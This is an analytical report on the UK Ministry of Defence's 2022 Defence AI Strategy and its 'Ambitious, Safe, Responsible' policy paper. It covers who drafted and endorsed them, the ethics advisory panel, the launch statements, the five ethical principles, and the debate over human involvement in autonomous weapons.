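# The ministers and officials behind the UK's 2022 Defence AI Strategy

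## Who produced the strategy, and who was responsible for it?

On 15 June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), the government department that runs defence policy and the armed forces, published two documents on artificial intelligence. The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (the strategy) was a plan for adopting AI in everything from office work to weapons. Its shorter companion, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (the policy paper), described how the department would do this safely, legally and ethically.

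Ministers, civil servants and military officers all contributed to the two documents. Ministers are politicians appointed by the prime minister, and they decide policy and answer for it in Parliament. Civil servants stay on when governments change and do most of the research, drafting and administration. Officers command the forces, and the most senior of them help run the department's headquarters. Officials normally write a government strategy, which is then approved by a minister and published under that minister's name. A signed foreword is therefore good evidence that a minister endorsed a text and took responsibility for it, but both forewords and launch speeches are poor evidence of who wrote it.

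The MOD said it wanted to become, in AI, "the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". It set four objectives: to make the department "AI ready", adopt AI quickly and on a large scale for military advantage, strengthen the British companies and researchers working on AI for defence and security, and shape global AI developments to promote security, stability and democratic values.

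### The people at the top in June 2022

Ben Wallace was Defence Secretary, the cabinet minister in charge of the MOD, from July 2019 to August 2023. He signed the strategy's foreword, but the chapters are unsigned. The foreword dwells on Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it was written after the invasion began in February 2022, though the chapters may be older. As head of the department, Wallace was politically responsible for both documents, including any parts he did not work on.

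Jeremy Quin was Minister for Defence Procurement, the junior minister responsible for buying equipment, from February 2020 to September 2022. He put the documents before Parliament, telling MPs in *Defence AI Strategy Launch* that he was "pleased to publish" the strategy. In doing so he answered to Parliament for the strategy, but his statement doesn't show how much of the policy he had shaped.

Laurence Lee, the Second Permanent Secretary and the MOD's second most senior civil servant, was the responsible official inside the department. According to his official biography, *Laurence Lee CMG*, he had spent most of his career in the Foreign Office and joined the MOD in June 2021. His portfolio covered digital change, cyber security, space, science and defence strategy as well as AI. The policy paper gave him "specific responsibility for AI policy across Defence", including oversight of the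 ethical framework, and called him the "senior responsible owner" for AI ethics. Lee held the post for a little under two years. The Ministry of Defence (2023) announced his successor, Paul Lincoln, on 20 April 2023, and Lincoln's biography, *Paul Lincoln CB OBE VR*, dates his appointment to that May.

Lee took over the ethics work from the Permanent Secretary, the department's top civil servant. In the terms of reference for its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, dated April 2020, the Ministry of Defence (2020) had made the Permanent Secretary responsible for chairing the panel and advising ministers on AI ethics. Sir Stephen Lovegrove was Permanent Secretary when the panel first met in March 2021, and soon left to become National Security Adviser. David Williams succeeded him and served from April 2021 to November 2025, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *David Williams*. By October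 2021 Lee was chairing the panel and describing his "new role as overall lead for AI ethics policy". Williams kept responsibility for health, safety and environmental protection, so different officials were responsible for the safety of AI systems and the ethics of using them.

The Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, the deputy head of the armed forces, shared the task of overseeing the strategy with Lee. Admiral Sir Tim Fraser held the post from 2019 to 2022. The MOD gave only his title in the two documents. He is also not listed as attending any of the ethics panel's meetings in 2021 and 2022, where a more junior general, the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for Military Strategy and Operations, held the military seat. It is unclear what part Fraser played in preparing the strategy, although his duties under it are clear.

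### How the department divided the work

The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit made AI policy on Lee's behalf from Head Office, the MOD's central headquarters. The MOD had created the unit in 2018 within its science and technology directorate. The unit set the rules for developing and using AI, including those on ethics and how much risk to accept, and provided the ethics panel's secretariat.

The Defence AI Centre, which reached its first working stage in April 2022, handled technical work. It was to provide shared tools and expertise, write technical standards and help promising projects grow. Its chief in summer 2022 was Air Commodore David Rowland, as Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022) shows. Three existing bodies jointly led the centre: Defence Digital, which runs the Ministry of Defence's information technology; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), its research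 arm; and the Future Capability Group of its equipment-buying organisation. The centre and the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit were together to keep the ministry's AI efforts consistent.

Strategic Command, the military headquarters for activities that the navy, army and air force share, had to make AI-enabled systems work together across the five "domains" in which the MOD expects to fight. It also led the detailed work of putting the policy paper into practice among military users. Professor Dame Angela McLean, the Chief Scientific Adviser, gave scientific and technical advice, with support from Dstl. The Chief Information Officer also gave advice, and ran the common networks and computing that AI projects would depend on.

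The MOD's large spending units, such as the army and the other front-line commands, would build or buy most of the AI. If the army wanted software to help plan a supply route, for example, it would own and pay for the project, follow the policy unit's rules, draw on the Defence AI Centre's tools and run the software on the Chief Information Officer's networks. Someone in the army's own chain of command would answer for the system's safety, and the army would have to name an officer accountable for carrying out the ethics policy.

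This explains why the Defence AI Strategy states that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", even though Lee and the Vice Chief had specific duties. They were to "oversee and drive" activity across the department, and they owned the overall implementation plan. Every command and spending unit had to submit a formal response within six months, and the two men had to scrutinise and agree each one. They also co-chaired the Defence Technology and Innovation Board, which was to review AI every year and oversee a rewrite of the strategy after two years.

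Specific people were responsible for the strategy, but no one person was responsible for AI as a whole. Two identifiable people had to hold the annual review, while the command that fielded a particular system would be the first held responsible if it went wrong. There is a case for this arrangement, since a headquarters official could hardly supervise the more than 200 AI research programmes that the MOD counted in 2022. But it left responsibility divided. When a House of Commons committee later asked who was in charge, the minister James Cartlidge named the Defence Secretary "ultimately" and the Second Permanent Secretary day to day.

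Outsiders saw the difficulty within a week of publication. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues welcomed much of the document but asked how the MOD would assign responsibility for safety and ethics. They suggested the "three lines" model common in private companies, which separates the people who manage a risk from those who oversee it and those who independently check both. The MOD's scheme provided well for the first two groups but less well for independent checking, at least for ethics, where the panel could only advise Lee.

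### How the MOD made its ethics principles

The policy paper contained five ethical principles for military AI, and their development is the best-documented part of the exercise. The MOD worked on them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body. According to CDEI's own account, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), it helped consult more than 100 people, including critics of defence, and ran workshops in which academics, companies and officials invented future scenarios and debated how government should respond. The MOD and CDEI also tested the draft principles on hypothetical military uses of AI.

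Much of this work was finished before the ethics panel first met, on 1 March 2021. At that meeting, Dr Chris Moore-Bick, the MOD's head of science and technology policy, told members that the department had already consulted more than 120 people from over 80 organisations. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), he added that the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit "has created a set of ethical principles", so the panel's job was to criticise a draft.

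Some of the advice changed the published principles. The first was called "Humanity" in the draft. Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford specialist in digital ethics, thought the wording risky because nobody could disagree with it. Richard Moyes, who runs the campaign group Article 36, and the consultant Dr Darrell Jaya-Ratnam found that it overlapped confusingly with the law of armed conflict. The published version is called "Human-Centricity". Taddeo also objected that the draft on "Accountability" confused accountability with responsibility, and the heading became "Responsibility" in the final text. Moyes and Dr Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch-born specialist in autonomous weapons, wanted to separate accountability from human control, but the published principle still covers both.

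By June 2022 the panel had fifteen members. Five were from the MOD: Lee (the chair), McLean, Lieutenant General Roly Walker, the strategy director Polly Scully and the security policy chief Dominic Wilson. Five held university posts: Taddeo, the international lawyer Dapo Akande, the computer scientist Gopal Ramchurn, and two professors of military ethics, Peter Lee and David Whetham. The other five were Nick Colosimo of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems; Jaya-Ratnam; Moyes; the technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the government's AI Council; and Ekelhof, who was on exchange at the Pentagon's AI centre and took part in a personal capacity.

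That is a broader range of opinion than an internal committee would offer, though some of the outsiders had ties to the department. Colosimo's employer sells to the MOD, and Taddeo held an ethics fellowship linked to Dstl. Under the terms of reference, the department was to publish members' conflicts of interest, but the membership list in the policy paper has job titles and no declarations. Three weeks after the launch, the panel discussed its future and broadly preferred to stay informal. One reason recorded in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022) was that members with formal policy-making powers would have to declare their interests in companies.

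The MOD stated in the policy paper that the panel had played no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. Moyes's name in an annex therefore does not show that Article 36 approved of the department's position on weapons. Taddeo later told a House of Lords committee that members had so far only received drafts and "give[n] feedback", according to evidence quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023).

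### Delay, and the question of authorship

The MOD had meant to publish much sooner. At a second meeting in March 2021, officials told the panel that the principles would appear within an AI strategy "in the coming months", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021). In May, The Stack reported a similar promise from General Sir Patrick Sanders, then head of Strategic Command. The minutes show that by 7 October the department aimed to publish the policy paper in the week of 18 October and the strategy by the end of the year. Both came out in June 2022. The panel did not meet between October and June, although members had agreed to reconvene early in 2022.

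Some text from before the delay seems to remain in both documents. The policy paper has "Defence AI Strategy 2022" on its cover but "Defence AI Strategy 2021" in its governance section, which on its own could be a typing error. The strategy has a similar inconsistency. In one chapter the Defence AI Centre has already reached its initial operating stage, but in another, getting it there is still an "immediate" priority. These inconsistencies fit the minutes, which are the main evidence of the delay. The minutes contain no reason for it.

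The stated length of the consultation may be another leftover from an earlier draft. The policy paper cites "over 18 months of consultation" on the principles, which looks low for June 2022. Lovegrove told the panel in March 2021 that more than a year of consultation and policy work had already been done, so the work began in early 2020 at the latest. Eighteen months from then is autumn 2021, when the MOD had first planned to publish the paper.

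Neither the strategy nor the policy paper names an author, and both are Crown copyright, as official publications usually are. There is strong evidence that the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit wrote the principles with help from CDEI. The unit's staff presented each draft to the panel and revised it in response to the panel's comments. The evidence that the unit wrote the rest of the policy paper is nearly as strong. In October 2021 it undertook to review what the paper should contain on autonomous weapons and to add the panellists' names. It is less clear who wrote the strategy. The unit briefed the panel on the strategy's progress and was to lead the planned rewrite, so it very probably coordinated the text. Many other teams must have contributed, because the strategy covers subjects as varied as cloud computing, pay, export controls and nuclear weapons.

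Outsiders also advised on the strategy, though others wrote it. Whittlestone and colleagues, who worked at two research centres on extreme risks and one on AI governance, disclosed that they had given feedback on "elements of earlier drafts". One of their institutions, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had a secondee at the July 2022 panel meeting, but the minutes do not show when the secondment began or what the person had worked on. King's College London's *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credits Whetham with helping to develop the principles.

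The individual drafters remain unknown. The MOD blacked out the names of junior staff before releasing the panel's minutes, including those of the officials who introduced the drafts. The head of the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit in June 2022 also cannot be identified with confidence from public sources. Moore-Bick is the obvious candidate because he spoke for the policy at the panel's meetings and was head of science and technology policy, the directorate to which the unit belonged. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023), from September 2023, list him as head of both the directorate and the unit, but the minutes from 2021 and July 2022 list him only as head of the directorate.

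## What did the leaders say when they launched it?

The strategy's drafters are anonymous, but four leaders publicly argued for it the day it appeared. Wallace signed the foreword. Quin launched the document at the AI Summit, an industry conference during London Tech Week, and made a written statement to Parliament. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, director of military digitisation at Strategic Command, spoke at the summit, and Lee published an article addressed to the AI industry.

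The leaders used much of the same wording, as colleagues launching a departmental document usually do. The shared phrases are therefore weak evidence of what any one of them thought, and the differences between their statements are more informative.

### The launch on 15 June 2022

Quin seems not to have attended the launch in person. Wodecki (2022), in *AI Summit 2022*, reported from the event that the minister unveiled the strategy in "a recorded message from the Falklands". The business technology site TechInformed wrote that he spoke "via video link", without saying where he was. Other accounts, including techUK's *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and the blog post by Defence Digital, mention only that he launched it. The Falklands detail is plausible, since the fortieth anniversary of the Argentine surrender there had fallen the day before, but it comes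 from one reporter.

He made his statement to the Commons in writing, so MPs could not question him on the spot. If Wodecki is right about the recording, the delegates in London could not question him either.

The MOD's press release also announced that Dstl had awarded a £7 million contract to Kainos, a Northern Ireland software company, to carry out AI experiments with the AI company Faculty and the defence specialists Actica. According to Pathfinder International's *Future Of UK Defence Artificial Intelligence Launched*, which reprinted most of the release, the work would support up to 20 data science jobs and create specialist roles in safe and ethical AI. Dr Paul Kealey of Dstl stressed that Kainos was a "brand new supplier" with civilian experience, which made it a convenient example of the partnerships the MOD wanted. The contract was small compared with the MOD's planned research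 spending. The 2021 Defence Command Paper, the MOD's plan for reshaping the armed forces, had promised at least £6.6 billion for research and development over four years, about a thousand times as much.

### Ben Wallace's foreword

Wallace began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which he wrote had brought "industrial-age warfare" back to Europe. He said Britain's forces had to be ready for such warfare while also dealing with hostile activity short of war. To meet these challenges, the MOD had to put research and experiment first, and AI was "essential to Defence modernisation". Wallace moved quickly from the war to AI without pointing to anything AI had done in Ukraine, and an industrial-age war is at least as good an argument for artillery shells as for software. The phrase about modernisation also predates the invasion and comes from the AI passage of the 2021 Command Paper.

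He then asked readers to imagine a soldier who had trained in simulations and carried a device that used footage from hundreds of small drones to recommend courses of action. The soldier would make the decisions, but would have little means of checking the AI's advice because a person could not watch the thousands of hours of footage behind it.

Wallace's other examples went further. He imagined autonomous resupply systems and combat vehicles "delivering supplies and effects", a military term that can include the results of firing weapons. He also imagined ships defending themselves with directed energy weapons, such as lasers, and very fast software for detecting targets. The press release kept the autonomous combat vehicles but mentioned them delivering only supplies. The passage of Quin's speech that TechInformed quoted didn't mention combat vehicles, only "autonomous resupply systems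 delivering kit". But the speech was bolder in one respect, because Quin said "We shall have" where Wallace had written "imagine".

Wallace complained that AI is "all too often spoken about as a potential threat". He accepted that it was a threat "in the hands of our adversaries" and that its military use "raises profound issues", but he did not name those issues, so the only danger he described was its use by adversaries. The same day, CDEI, the MOD's partner on the ethics principles, published a list of concerns that applied equally to Britain's own forces. It included the unpredictability of AI, gaps in responsibility when people delegate to autonomous systems, weaker human control, and the possibility that weapons might operate with no human involvement.

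Wallace responded to the "profound issues" by asking readers to think of the AI-enabled devices they have at home and consider whether the country shouldn't use the same technology to defend itself. This is a reasonable point for much of what the MOD wanted to do. Software that sorts records or plans deliveries differs little from its civilian equivalent, and it would be odd to deny it to the armed forces.

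Comparing military AI to a smart speaker does not answer the worry about weapons. When a smart speaker mishears its owner, the owner repeats the request, but a targeting system that mistakes a tractor for a tank may kill someone before anybody notices. Unlike the speaker's owner, a person in a weapon's path did not choose the system and cannot unplug it. A weapon also has to work against opponents who are trying to make it fail. In the strategy, the Ministry of Defence warned that adversaries would try to "poison" its data, corrupt its hardware and interfere with its communications.

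Some critics would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 180 organisations, argues that machines which target people dehumanise them by reducing them to "data points", according to Computer Weekly's *MoD sets out strategy to develop military AI with private sector*. Wallace's comparison with household gadgets can't answer that objection, however reliable the gadgets are. He was probably arguing for AI in general and leaving weapons to the policy paper, but he placed the comparison directly after the "profound issues", where a reader would expect an answer to them.

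The foreword remains Wallace's main known statement on AI. On 18 July 2023, presenting a revised Command Paper shortly before he left office, he told MPs that AI, quantum technology and robotics were "proving themselves vital on the battlefields of Ukraine", according to Hansard's *Tuesday 18th July 2023* (2023). He had left out this link between Ukraine and AI a year earlier, and he still gave no example of AI being used there.

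In the same speech, Wallace listed "a trade-off between assurance levels and operational impact" as one of the war's lessons. Assurance is the checking that shows equipment will work as intended. He was talking about equipment in general, and thought a solution that is 80% right and available now is often better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Applying that view to AI would be hard to reconcile with the MOD's own principle that AI systems must be "demonstrably safe".

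Lord Browne, a former Labour Defence Secretary, gave a much stronger warning about AI in 2026. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, he compared the danger from AI that would far exceed human abilities to that of nuclear war.

### Jeremy Quin on speed and human judgement

In the press release, Quin said that the wars of the future may be "won or lost on the speed and efficacy of AI technology". The line is almost unchanged from the 2021 Command Paper, which had "the AI solutions employed" in place of "AI technology". The strategy's executive summary quotes the line and credits the Command Paper. Tickell (2021), then deputy head of the army, had already used it without credit in *The Integrated Review and the Bet on Tech*, a speech to an arms fair. Copinger-Symes and Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI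 policy, made the same point at the summit. Quin added that Britain's approach must be "rapid, ambitious and comprehensive", which is also from the executive summary. He was giving the department's established view, which predated the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The word "may" makes the claim hard to refute, because it would still be true if AI made little difference. The strategy's most concrete support for the claim is a trial from May 2021, in which soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine-learning program to process information about terrain and surroundings. The MOD reported a "significant reduction in planning time" and results at least as good as the human team's. This is promising, but the trial took place during an exercise, and the MOD's short account of it contains no figures.

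Tickell described what seems to have been the same trial and called the early results impressive. He then spent much of his speech on what could go wrong, and was franker about it than Quin was in his reported launch remarks. He said staff had to be able to work without the software when it failed or an enemy disrupted it. He warned that an opponent might manipulate the data to steer a commander towards a particular decision, and that if the army cut its numbers in expectation of technological gains that never came, it would just be smaller and weaker.

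Quin's other main point was that human judgement "will always be necessary" in some cases. Those words are the press release's paraphrase of his speech, and neither the release nor the reports from the summit include an example. An example would have helped, because his two points are in tension. If speed decides wars, the time a person takes to make any decision is a disadvantage. In the strategy, the Ministry of Defence expected new technologies to "compress decision times dramatically" and often to require responses "at machine speed".

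The two can be reconciled if people keep the slower decisions, such as whether to attack and within what limits, and leave the fastest ones, such as stopping an incoming missile, to machines. But somebody has to specify which decisions go to machines, and Quin left that to the policy paper.

### Tom Copinger-Symes on the adversary

Copinger-Symes suggested that strategic competition was more intense than at any time in his career. He said Britain's opponents, both states and other armed groups, were "enthusiastically using AI" to counter "our conventional dominance", meaning the West's superiority in non-nuclear forces. Wodecki reported him as saying that Britain's forces therefore had to become "AI-ready" very rapidly. This argument holds as long as cheap systems reduce the value of expensive ones, even if AI cannot win wars by itself.

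The strategy contains two relevant cases. One is the S-70 Okhotnik, a 25-ton Russian jet drone that was still in flight testing. Russia claimed that it had artificial intelligence. The other is a 2017 attack in which Houthi forces in Yemen badly damaged a Saudi frigate with an uncrewed boat full of explosives. The MOD thought the boat was probably a converted fishing skiff and did not attribute the hit to AI. The attack is good evidence that cheap uncrewed weapons can threaten a warship, but we can learn little about AI from it.

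Copinger-Symes may have been right about the adversaries, but his conclusion about speed needs a qualification. Nine months earlier, Tickell had said that the army urgently needed to put its data in order first, and that digitising before then would "undoubtedly see us fail". The two generals may not have disagreed much, since "AI ready" in the strategy mostly meant this kind of preparation: training, recruitment, data and computing.

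The only reassurance about risk that Wodecki reported from Copinger-Symes resembled Wallace's. Copinger-Symes said AI's potential in our personal lives "is the same as on the battlefield", because in both it enhances what people can do. The objections to Wallace's comparison also apply to his.

### Laurence Lee's appeal to the AI industry

TechInformed reported that Lee spoke in the same session as Quin. But the words it attributed to him closely match his written article, and Computer Weekly said they came from a blog published before the summit, so the article is the safest record of his argument.

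Lee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Our Defence and Security*, began by saying that the MOD could not keep its edge alone because private companies invest far more in technology than governments do. He called the British AI sector a "strategic national resource", as vital as coal and steel had been in the industrial age. Quin also used the coal comparison. In return for the sector's help, Lee offered simpler access to military data, computing and test facilities, and fewer barriers for small companies.

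Lee wrote that the offer might not be enough, because the MOD's efforts would fail if AI companies and researchers did "not want to work with us". This is a weakness in his comparison with coal, since AI depends on engineers, who can refuse a contract or change jobs. He conceded that AI is "not infallible". Biased algorithms, or systems whose behaviour became unpredictable over time, could lead to "undesirable or unethical outcomes", and such concerns could be "particularly acute" in defence. He accepted that companies and academics were right to demand confidence in the MOD, which would have to earn their trust.

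Of the four, only Lee described how Britain's own AI might go wrong. He also gave the MOD a practical reason to care about ethics, which may persuade a busy organisation better than a principle would. But the MOD would lose that incentive if all its suppliers became eager to sell, even though the risk of a biased or unpredictable system would be the same.

The industry bodies that responded were already eager. Julian David, chief executive of the technology trade association techUK, called the strategy and the extra research money "a fantastic opportunity" for British companies. Turner (2022), in *Reaction to the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, reports that Kevin Craven, chief executive of the defence and aerospace association ADS, was "confident" that industry could deliver the plans. Both men spoke for companies that stood to gain from the spending, so their welcome is poor evidence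 about whether researchers and engineers would stay away, as Lee feared.

### Advantage, risk and audience

Quin's emphasis differed between the press release and his statement to Parliament on the same day. In the press release he led with winning and losing wars. He left that line and Ukraine out of his statement to Parliament, although he still wrote of securing Britain's "military edge". He told MPs that getting the ethics right was "a particularly important requirement", and promised that the use of AI systems would "always be in line with UK values, standards and legal obligations". That is a firmer assurance than Lee gave the industry, since Lee admitted that AI could produce unethical outcomes.

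Lee and Copinger-Symes were both addressing the AI industry, but Lee wrote at length about trust, while Copinger-Symes, as reported, dwelt on the enemy. Since they shared an audience, much of the difference probably came from their jobs. Lee was responsible for AI ethics and Copinger-Symes for making the forces more digital. Wallace, whose readers included the public and every senior leader in defence, had the broadest readership and put the case for advantage most strongly. In the executive summary that follows his foreword, the MOD promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks" from AI, but none of the four is on record as mentioning those risks at the launch.

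## What did the documents commit the MOD to on AI risk and weapons?

At the launch, Wallace mentioned "profound issues" without naming them, and Quin did not specify which decisions machines would take. The policy paper gives more detail on both, and the Ministry of Defence acknowledged there that its own systems could pose many of the dangers CDEI listed, such as unpredictable behaviour and gaps in responsibility. A House of Lords committee examined the policy in 2023 and published a critical report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The government replied in February 2024.

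The strategy and the policy paper are policy, not law, and a later government can rewrite them. How far they bind the MOD therefore depends on their wording. Outsiders can hold ministers to promises that use "must" or "will always", while "seek to" and "explore" leave room to do very little. The MOD sometimes used both kinds of wording on the same subject. It wrote that it "always seeks to abide by its legal obligations", and at the foot of the same page that its use of AI "will always be in accordance" with the law.

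### The five ethical principles

The principles apply to every military use of AI, from design to disposal. They would cover, for example, army software that searches drone footage and marks the vehicles it classifies as military.

**Human-centricity** requires the MOD to assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including the "targets of military action", whom it must treat with respect. The army would have to consider both the analyst whose time the software saves and the family whose lorry it wrongly marks. The MOD added that it would take account of "military necessity", so the principle requires it to weigh harm but still permits some. The principle can also favour using AI, since the MOD saw a strong ethical case for any system that led to a more ethical outcome.

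**Responsibility** means that someone must answer for each part of the system, including parts that suppliers built. This principle contains the firmest rule of the five, which bars deployment "without clear lines of responsibility and accountability". The duty holder, the person who answers for activities that could endanger life, should refuse a system unless satisfied that their control over it matches the risks.

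**Understanding** covers training and design. The analysts would need to know what the software is for, how it tends to fail and when not to use it. The MOD admitted that some machine learning is a "black box" that nobody can fully explain, so it asked only for the ability to audit either the system or its outputs. It could therefore use software it could not fully explain, provided the results satisfied whoever was responsible.

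**Bias and harm mitigation** requires teams to look for skewed data and unexpected harms and reduce them "wherever possible". For example, if the army had trained software on desert footage, it would have to check the software again before using it over a European town.

**Reliability** means systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The army would have to set limits for acceptable performance and keep testing the software against them, particularly software that continued to learn in use.

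None of the principles sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum error rate. That is reasonable in a policy that covers both recruitment software and missiles, but it means how much they constrain the MOD depends on more detailed rules. The MOD did not issue those rules, JSP 936, until November 2024.

The campaign group Drone Wars UK had complained about this delay in 2023, after obtaining the ethics panel's papers under the Freedom of Information Act. It said that work on the guidance was going at "a snail's pace" while AI projects moved quickly. In April 2023, more than two years after the panel first met, the guidance was still in draft and one member saw no clear direction. The group blamed the MOD rather than the panel, whose members it thought had "a keen appetite for their work", and accused officials of being timid about giving outsiders a say.

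The evidence of delay is strong because it comes from the MOD's own minutes. Drone Wars UK also argued that senior officials were losing interest, but its evidence for this is mixed. Gaps of nine months or more between meetings support the claim. Drone Wars UK also noted that increasingly junior officials had chaired the panel, but that has ordinary explanations. Lee had taken over the ethics work, and a director general chaired the April 2023 meeting the day before the MOD announced Lee's successor.

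The government conceded in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that it had "more to do". It also defended the panel as useful, saying members had recently discussed how three real research projects applied the principles. Taddeo, a panel member, supported the panel but told the Lords that defence also needed bodies with "a stick" that could veto or review operations.

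### The comparison with electricity

The MOD's central choice was to judge AI projects by how they work rather than reject ideas "when they are still on the drawing board". If a proposed system seemed dangerous, engineers might be able to redesign it, or commanders might restrict its use. The MOD argued that limits imposed at the start would risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated".

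To explain this, it borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called AI "the new electricity". People planning a warship begin with what the ship should do, not with a debate about whether electricity makes it too dangerous to build. They deal with the risk of shocks and fires during design, manufacture and use, even if that means more research or a change in how the crew works.

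The comparison is accurate about how broad the technology is. Whittlestone and colleagues contrasted a simple statistical model, whose settings stay fixed after training, with a system that keeps changing after it enters service. Both are AI, but the second is much harder to check. A rule against "AI" would treat them alike, and nobody could sensibly approve or reject the whole field at once.

The comparison between AI and electricity works less well for safety. The MOD acknowledged "important differences" between the two but didn't name any. One difference is that engineers understand electricity and have more than a century of standards for it. Three pages later, the MOD wrote that some AI systems are unpredictable and hard to interpret, which creates new problems for testing and certification. If nobody can yet test a kind of system properly, the MOD can know before design starts that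 it shouldn't put one in a weapon.

Another difference is that electricity can power a gun, while AI may decide where to point it, which is the decision people object to. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots opposes any machine that targets people, so better engineering does not answer its objection.

A group led by Whittlestone, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, asked the MOD to set some red lines in advance. They also wanted it to re-examine its existing safety rules, which they thought would often be inadequate for modern AI. The MOD partly answered the first request in the policy paper, where it accepted that some ideas "may prove impossible to deliver in a safe and responsible manner". But it might discover this only after spending years and a great deal of money on a project, when the people involved would have strong reasons to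 call the result safe enough. The MOD later moved closer to its critics' position on the safety rules, and by 2024 it was assessing how the rules "may need to evolve".

### Weapons that select their own targets

The MOD did draw one red line in advance, around what it called "fully autonomous" weapons. Its position has three parts:

1. AI in weapons is allowed in principle.
2. Any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean that a person supervises it in real time, or that people set limits on its operation beforehand.
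3. A weapon that does those things without such involvement is unacceptable. The Ministry of Defence added that Britain has no such weapons and "no intention of developing them".

The last sentence describes only the government's present arsenal and plans, so a later government could change those plans without breaking a promise. The requirement for human involvement is firmer. The MOD backed it with a legal claim that using weapons without such involvement could not satisfy the law of armed conflict. If the claim is correct, a change of policy would not make such use lawful.

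The policy paper has one worked example, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. These fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometres a second. If the ship detected one 30 kilometres away, the crew would have less than 20 seconds to respond. That is enough time to press a button, but hardly enough to check the radar track, identify the object and then deal with a second missile. The MOD concluded that the ship might need defences that open fire "faster than a human could react".

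Under the policy, people would exercise control before the defences fired. The captain could decide whether the danger justified switching them to automatic, and the crew could restrict them to objects above a certain speed, on a course towards the ship and within a certain distance. The defences would then fire at anything that met those conditions until somebody switched them off.

This is close to existing practice. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2024), Lord Hamilton, a former defence minister who sat on the Lords committee, described the Royal Navy's Phalanx gun, which can operate manually or find and shoot at incoming targets by itself. He said that when the committee asked witnesses from Stop Killer Robots about Phalanx, they replied that their objections didn't apply to it.

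The MOD had chosen an example that even leading opponents of autonomous weapons could accept. The ship is defending itself against a missile with nobody aboard, and the open sea usually contains few civilians. An airliner might still stray into the danger area, but the ship's crew can watch for that, and the system need only be on briefly.

The same words could cover a much harder case, such as a drone that the army sends to search an area for armoured vehicles, with limits on where it may fly and what it may attack. In the same debate, Earl Attlee described such a drone finding an enemy battalion whose vehicles stood in a neat square, without camouflage, while the soldiers sat around campfires some distance away. An officer who had read the intelligence reports would realise that the soldiers had given up, but the drone might detect only tanks. An attack would then be wrong even though the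 limits set beforehand had worked exactly as intended.

Attlee thought that if an enemy jammed the signals to its drones, a country fighting for survival would have to let them attack without an operator or risk losing the war, so he did not conclude that countries would give up such weapons. This is the strongest practical argument against relying on live supervision, but it does not solve the problem of how a drone would recognise a surrender.

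The government accepted that the amount of human involvement should vary. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in its 2024 reply that a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a "complex urban environment". It listed factors to consider, including the system's purpose, the nature of the threat and the surroundings. But it set no minimum level of human involvement, such as a limit on how long a weapon may search without supervision or how large an area it may cover. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Professor Christian Enemark had told the committee that the idea of context-appropriate involvement might gain support abroad, but that working out what it means would help.

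The Earl of Minto, the minister who answered the Lords debate, said British forces would always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". But involvement doesn't guarantee meaningful control. Setting a few limits hours before an attack counts as involvement, but whether it amounts to meaningful control depends on how much can change in the meantime.

A further safeguard in the policy is its preference for "human-machine teaming", in which people and AI share a task. The MOD also stated that a more autonomous system is not necessarily more capable. Another safeguard is the legal review of every new weapon, which Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. A weapon that keeps learning is difficult to review because the forces may use a different version from the one the lawyers approved. The Lords asked the MOD to set thresholds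 for a new review. The ministry replied that one would be appropriate after "material changes" but did not define the term.

The ethics panel could have supplied more outside scrutiny, but it had no part in making the weapons policy. The committee asked the MOD to extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons, and the MOD replied that the existing terms of reference already covered them. If so, the MOD could have consulted the panel in 2022 on its most contentious policy.

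### The argument over a definition

The Lords committee accepted the aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible", but concluded that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", according to *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), UK Parliament's summary of its report. One of the committee's main complaints was that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

According to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*, the MOD had previously defined these weapons as systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that hardly any real machine would meet. An earlier Lords committee called this definition "clearly out of step" with other countries.

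The 2023 committee proposed a plainer test. A weapon would be fully autonomous if, once activated, it could "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention". Under the MOD's policy, limits set beforehand can keep a weapon out of the forbidden category, whereas the committee's definition depends only on what the weapon can do after someone switches it on. The automatic ship defences in the MOD's own example might count as fully autonomous under this definition, unless shooting at a missile is not "lethal force". That would make it harder for the government to say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

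The government refused to adopt the definition. The Ministry of Defence objected that the definition was based on a weapon's potential and left out the controls that people might apply. It also feared that campaigners and other governments would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British defence interests when Russia was at war in Ukraine. Minto added that countries that ignore international law could use a definition to restrict those that obey it.

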